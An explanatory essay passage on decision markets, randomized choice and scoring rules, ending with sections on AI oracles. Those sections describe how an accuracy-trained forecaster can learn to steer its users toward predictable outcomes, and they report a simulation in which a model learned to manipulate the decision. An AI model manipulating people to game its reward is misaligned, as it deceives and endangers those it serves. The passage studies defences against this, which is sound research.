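niplav and Claude+ (2024), in *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, give the markets' logarithmic scores for the two completed experiments as −0.326 and −0.333. These correspond to a probability of about 72% on what actually happened, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Two results say little about accuracy, and niplav admits to choosing favorable assumptions for the calculation in the title.

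### Assumptions that remain untested

The urn experiment supports the theory's premise that some people will lie to steer a decision when they gain from it. The coin market shows that traders also consider which bets will be voided, even when they are playing for points. Neither tested the remedy. The replication market used the remedy but had nothing to compare it with, and its stakes were too small to show whether people stay honest when a rare action could cost them a large sum. None of these trials tested whether forecasters would trust a decision maker to carry out a harmful action because a random draw required it.

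In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post to which he added a note in January 2026, Hanson wrote that he hoped to run laboratory experiments soon. The urn experiment would need only a small change to test the weighted score. Two groups could face the same 90% rule, one with ordinary scores and the other with scores divided by the choice probability. In the example with urn B priced at 60, the expected payments in points of logarithmic score would be:

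| Trader's report | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A at 68, B at 32 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Dishonest: A at 31, B at 32 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

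## Arguments over choosing at random in practice

In the urn experiments, a computer made the draw and acted on it, so nobody could overrule it. Most decision makers can overrule a draw and have good reason to. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who must hire one of two developers and uses a market to forecast which is more likely to finish on time. To keep the forecasters honest, the manager must sometimes hire the slower developer. But the forecasts are already in by the time of the draw, so hiring the slower developer can no longer improve them. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and say that practical use of decision markets probably depends on finding a more credible mechanism.

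### Keeping the promise to randomize

Even mild doubts about the promise can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the solar and wind company announces the 90% rule and divides scores by 0.9 or 0.1. Traders suspect that it may overrule a draw that picks the worse-looking option. Let h be the chance that it goes through with such a draw. The last trader expects h × 2/9 from honesty. If the trader puts wind at 0.33 so that solar looks better, the expected payment is

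(2/9)(1 − 0.1h)/0.9 − 0.0098h.

Honesty is better only if h is above about 0.96, so a company that honors nine bad draws in ten is not reliable enough.

The company also has a lot to gain by breaking its commitment to follow the draw. If a point is worth $1,000 and a profitable investment is worth $1 million, going through with solar costs the company $66,667 in expected profit and an average payment of $2,222 to the trader. Making bad draws rarer doesn't reduce the incentive to overrule them. If solar's probability ε is 0.001, the expected loss of profit is the same, but the average payment rises to $222,222.

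A good record would reassure traders, but it takes time to build. Under the 90% rule, an honest company has a 10% chance of making 22 decisions in a row without a bad draw. If ε is 0.01, it has the same chance of making 230 in a row without one, so a company that always cheats could escape suspicion for years.

One remedy is for the company to bind its choice to a public number it doesn't control, such as a state lottery result published after the market closes. It could forfeit a deposit if it takes any action other than the one selected. The lottery exposes cheating, and under the 90% rule, a deposit of more than $68,889 makes cheating unprofitable. In principle, this elicits a forecast for every action on the list. But the list can't include illegal actions, or those so harmful that the company would rather lose any deposit it could afford. An action may also turn out differently when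 the lottery forces it than when the company chooses it. If the manager gives less help to a developer with a worse forecast, the forecasts affect the outcome directly, and the proof of honesty no longer holds.

The promise is easier to believe when decisions are small and reversible. The manager could choose one developer partly at random for a two-week trial and score forecasts of how the trial goes. The scores wouldn't cover anything a trial can't reveal, such as how the developer would perform over several years.

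The company can also remove unacceptable actions from the menu before anyone makes a forecast. The remaining actions all keep a positive probability, so forecasts of them can still be honest. But the company learns nothing about the actions it removed, even if forecasters know that one of them is better than the company thinks. Removing actions in advance also doesn't help when the company learns of the danger only from the forecasts. If traders report that a wind farm on the menu would probably cause a fatal accident, the company must either keep a chance of building it or break its promise.

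### Prices that reflect the reasons for a choice

A separate argument for randomizing is that conditional prices can reflect correlation rather than causation. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight gives the example of a play-money market on whether a nuclear weapon would be launched in combat in 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Declaring a no-fly zone might make a launch more likely, but it might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. In that case, not declaring one would do less to prevent a launch than the prices suggest.

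*Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem with a board that may dismiss its chief executive. Hanson's example uses a continuous range of share prices, simplified here to two equally likely cases. In the first, the shares will be worth $100 if the executive goes and $80 if the executive stays. In the second, they will be worth $120 and $130. Speculators don't know which case holds, so on their information dismissal is better, at an average of $110 against $105. The board does know, and will dismiss the executive only in the first case. If the market refunds bets on the action not taken, the price is therefore $100 for dismissal and $130 for keeping the executive. A shareholder who read these prices as advice would wrongly favor keeping the executive.

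Hanson designed his example as a worst case and found the problem rare across the other patterns he tried. The problem disappears if the board trades on what it knows before the decision, because the prices then contain the same information as the choice. He also recommends announcing when the decision will be made and paying more for information just before then.

As with the two coins, random choice isn't enough if the market still gives refunds. If the board does the opposite of what it prefers 10% of the time, the prices are $102 for dismissal and $125 for keeping the executive, so the wrong action still has the higher price. Dividing payouts by the choice probabilities, with no refunds, gives the correct prices of $110 and $105.

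Dynomight proposes another solution, which Hanson had also described in a version with two dice. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker may decide however they like, including by following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and the decision maker chooses by coin toss. For research funding, Dynomight suggests running markets on a hundred proposed trials, funding a random 5% to settle the bets, and using the prices to pick another 10%.

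With two options, the die and coin give each forecast a 1 in 40 chance of being tested, whatever anyone reports. An ordinary strictly proper score therefore rewards honesty without dividing by the choice probability. The decision maker can also use private information when the die lands on any of the other 19 faces, and doesn't need to know their own choice probabilities. But most outcomes go unused. If the decision maker otherwise takes the better option, the worse one has a 2.5% chance of being chosen, the same as under a weighted rule with ε at 0.025. The weighted rule, however, tests forecasts of the better option 97.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the die.

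Dynomight also describes "bet re-weighting", which applies importance weighting to bets. In one example, a blogger wants to know which banned commenters would deserve reinstatement if he read their appeals. He reads every appeal that the market gives more than a 25% chance, and one in ten of the rest, with the stakes on those multiplied by ten.

The next table separates the two problems. A trader may gain by steering the choice even if no news arrives and nobody has private information, and selection bias can distort prices even if no trader can affect the choice.

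| Arrangement | Removes the gain from steering? | Removes selection bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Some random choices, with refunds for actions not taken | No | Only in part |
| Closing prices decide, with no later news | No | Yes |
| Random choice, with payouts divided by choice probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Bets count only when a die calls for a coin toss | Yes | Yes |

Hanson considers random choice effective but wasteful. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one, so he suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. This rule never adopts a proposal that looks bad, so a trader can falsely call a good proposal harmful without the claim being tested.

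A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on a random rejection. They would, because if half of all proposals get good news, only about 5% of rejections are random, and the price conditional on rejection mostly reflects proposals that got bad news. Bets that counted only after random rejections would show what happens when the decision maker turns down a proposal that looked good. That is the right comparison for judging the accepted proposals, but it gives no information about the others.

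Some choices can't be made at random. Dynomight hopes, for example, that NATO wouldn't decide whether to impose a no-fly zone by tossing a coin. For elections, Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is very close, since the winner is then nearly random. Dynomight points out that a close result can change what follows, such as when one candidate would dispute a narrow loss.

### The argument that randomization cannot work

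In 2026, a critic of futarchy (Hanson's name for government by decision markets) argued that randomization presents a dilemma. If the decision maker overrides the market at random, prices remain biased unless most decisions are random. If bets count only after random decisions, wealthy traders can sway the decision for little money.

The first half of the dilemma depends on refunds. Suppose a city may build an expensive monument, and traders regard approval as a sign of a strong economy. The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Average income will be 100 if it is strong and 60 if it is weak, and the monument lowers income by 2 either way. If the city approves the monument 90% of the time in a strong economy and 10% of the time in a weak one, the price conditional on approval is 94 and the price conditional on rejection is 64. Deciding 5% of cases by coin toss moves these prices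 only to 93.2 and 64.8, so a wasteful monument still looks valuable.

The importance-weighted payout is a counterexample to the critic's conclusion that no payout scheme can both reveal a policy's effects and let decision makers act on them. If the city divides payouts by the choice probabilities that follow from the prices, the expected values are 78 with the monument and 80 without it. This holds even if the disfavored option has only a 2.5% chance of being chosen, provided traders are risk-neutral and have no stake in the decision.

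Defenders of futarchy have another reply, which applies even with refunds. A trader whose own purchase would tip the decision can't treat approval as evidence of what other people know. If this trader thinks a strong economy and a weak one are equally likely, the monument contract is worth 78 to them. This effect limits the bias near the moment of decision, but not while news can still arrive.

The second half of the dilemma is more serious. Suppose two contractors compete for a government contract, and bets count only one time in 100, when a coin decides between them. The rest of the time, officials choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor who keeps its own price higher therefore has a 79.2% chance of winning this way, but its bets on itself count only 0.5% of the time. If the contract is worth $1 million, it could afford to lose as much as

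0.792/0.005 × $1 million ≈ $158 million

in the rare case that the bets count. An honest trader has little reason to resist. Correcting an error of 10 cents on the dollar earns an average of 0.05 cents for each dollar tied up, and government bonds would pay more.

With larger stakes, manipulating a price would cost as much on average as in an ordinary prediction market. Wang and Pfeiffer's market gives no refunds, and an asset tied to an event with a 0.5% chance would pay $200 instead of $1. On average, a trader who corrects a 10-cent error would then gain 10 cents per asset, and a contractor who overpays by 10 cents would lose 10 cents per asset. However, honest traders would lose their whole stake at least 199 times out of 200.

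Defenders have suggested several ways to finance such bets. An organizer could pay slightly more than $10,000 to insure a $10 million subsidy that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming due. Traders could use claims that pay only if the random event occurs as collateral, which would cost about half a cent per dollar when the event has a 0.5% chance. Or an organizer could run 1,000 markets and announce that all but one will be void, so the same money could back bets in all of them. Letting traders bet without collateral would be simpler, but those who lost might not pay.

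As with the solar lobbyists, none of this stops a contractor who gains more from the decision than it loses on its bets.

### AI forecasters and catastrophic actions

Some researchers have proposed limiting powerful AI systems to answering questions, in the hope that these systems, called oracles, would be safer. If training rewards an oracle for accuracy, it may learn to steer its users toward predictable outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that, in the extreme case, a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

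Conditional forecasts with weighted scores would remove this incentive, but Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. They also may not know their own choice probabilities. The divergence estimator avoids the second problem but not the first. Very small probabilities also require a lot of training data. If ε is one in a million, a system needs a million decisions on average to observe a rare action once.

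Hudson instead proposes scoring two or more forecasters against one another. With two, each receives

own score − other forecaster's score,

using a strictly proper score for the action taken. The decision maker believes the more favorable forecast for each action and takes the one that looks best, without randomizing.

Suppose both forecasters know that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. If both report that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and each forecaster expects zero. This shared lie is unstable because either forecaster can do better by reporting 2/5 for wind. The company then switches to wind, and under the quadratic score the honest forecaster expects 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. A forecaster who exaggerates solar's chance also does worse than an honest rival, because the company chooses solar and the exaggerated forecast is scored.

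In equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the company always takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it. Forecasts for the other action can still be wrong, but only within limits. If one forecaster puts solar at zero, the other can report 0.41, cause the company to choose solar, and win because 0.41 is closer to the truth. Equilibrium forecasts for solar must lie between 0.27 and 0.40, whereas a single forecaster paid on its forecast for the action taken could have given any figure below wind's.

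Hudson proves that among methods that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. Zero-sum scoring can also be combined with partial randomization, in which the decision maker chooses at random among the acceptable actions and never takes the catastrophic ones. Under fairly mild conditions on the decision rule, the forecasts are honest for every action that has a positive probability of being chosen, and the decision maker excludes the same actions as they would if they knew the truth. A single forecaster could falsely claim that an action is catastrophic and never be tested, because the decision maker would not take that action, but a second forecaster can gain by contradicting the claim.

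The theorems assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they don't, even honest forecasts can lead to a bad choice. Suppose one forecaster knows the true figures and the other mistakenly puts solar at 2/3. The company believes the more favorable forecast and chooses solar. The better-informed forecaster then expects to win 2/9 of a point, but would expect nothing if the company chose wind, because the two forecasters agree on wind. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help here, because solar's average of 1/2 is still higher than wind's 2/5.

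Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained only for accuracy on the action taken learned to influence the choice. Its forecasts of all the actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Training on the zero-sum score avoided both problems. It also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and worked best when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model.

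The main experiments don't test whether a decision maker can do without randomization, because the decision rule gave every action some chance of being chosen. Results were similar in a check that allowed only actions of above-median value. Versions of one model also share most of their information, so they fit the theory better than competing independent experts would.

### Paying for results

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a simpler approach, in which the expert picks the action and receives a share of its value. An expert who earns one point for a profit recommends wind, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. The company doesn't need a second expert or a random draw, but it doesn't learn the probabilities.

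Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score can also make the forecast honest. In this example, the company could give the expert one point for a profit plus half the quadratic score for the action taken. This total equals Chen and Kash's quasi-strictly proper score plus a constant half point, so it has the same strengths and the same weakness, which is that the expert has no reason to be honest about actions the company doesn't take. If the company added the full quadratic score instead of half, an expert choosing between actions with chances of profit of 0 and 0.2 would prefer the one with no chance, because its failure is easier to predict.

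Hudson objects that paying for results requires measuring how good an outcome is. This is difficult when an AI system has wide influence, and paying for results can fail if the outcome changes what people want or prevents them from reporting honestly. Zero-sum scoring requires only a record of what happened and a decision maker who can rank the forecasts.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests a way to judge results when there is nothing to compare them with. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list, the users fund it along with another drawn at random, and reward the oracle based on the difference between the two projects' results. The users pay for an extra project but don't have to give up the recommended one.

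### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal, the counterfactual oracle, randomizes whether people see the answer. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. The oracle can't raise its score by manipulating readers, because only answers that nobody reads are scored.

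This works like Dynomight's die, except that when the rare event occurs, the users only have to go without the answer instead of taking a bad action. The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. To learn whether a medical treatment works, the users would have to test the treatment after an erasure, so comparing several risky actions would still require taking them.

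The design also requires users to commit to not asking a second oracle the same question when they lose an answer, which they will be tempted to do. If the first oracle predicts that they will ask, it will forecast a world in which people read the second answer, which is not what the users wanted to know.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the limitation with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A forecast had no effect if nobody read it. If people did read it, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for those that people read.

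*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that a person reading the answer already knows that its premise is false. It favors forecasts that take their own effect into account. In the example, that forecast would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But there are often several such forecasts, and picking one influences what happens. A conditional forecast avoids this problem if its actions cover all the ways people might respond.

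*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures occur only in the system's planning model. Users never lose an answer, but the answers' accuracy then depends on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads them.

### Conditions that nobody would carry out

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, considers asking an AI model what people would write in hypothetical worlds. It suggests, for example, a world where a nuclear war has set back civilization but left enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. Researchers would not want such a war, so they could never test the forecast by choosing at random whether to cause one.

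These forecasts also have a form of selection bias. The model learns that certain observations occurred, and may infer an unwelcome reason for them. Suppose it gives a 1% chance that a malicious superintelligent AI already exists and could fake any observation the users ask about. If the observations would otherwise have a 0.1% chance, the model should conclude that the AI exists with probability

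0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

The model's answer may then be a forecast of what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against using conditions that the model considers less likely than such an AI already existing. A public lottery would explain an unusual action without such an AI, but there is no equivalent explanation for a nuclear war.

### Identifying the better-informed decision maker

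An organization could avoid committing to a random draw by letting an expert make its decisions and replacing the expert if a rival proves better informed. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this arrangement with a government and an opposition. In each period, the government takes an action and the opposition recommends one, but the public sees only the result of the government's action. One side knows everything the other knows, and more. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed.

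Babichenko considers tests that give each period a numerical score and pick the winner from the long-run average. If the government and the opposition choose at the same time, one such test always identifies the better-informed side. With two options, the government's score for each period is the value of the result if the two choices match, and minus that value if they differ. The government wins if its average score is zero or more. It can always achieve this when it knows at least as much as the opposition, but a better-informed opposition can push the average below zero.

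The test leads to bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. If the government always took the better option, the opposition would always name the other and win. In equilibrium, the government takes the better option only one time in ten, so it gets an average value of 1.8 instead of 9.

Babichenko proves that this conflict is unavoidable. With two options, no scoring test can always identify the better-informed side and also guarantee more than half of the welfare the government could have achieved. Tossing a coin for every decision already achieves half. If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test can reliably identify the better-informed side, except when one option has a known value and the opposition chooses first.

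The theorem doesn't apply to importance-weighted scores, because the people competing to look well informed only report probabilities, and someone else makes the decisions. In principle, the decision maker can take the better-looking option almost every time and still learn, over many decisions, which forecaster knows more. But the decision maker must be willing to take the worse-looking option when the random draw selects it.
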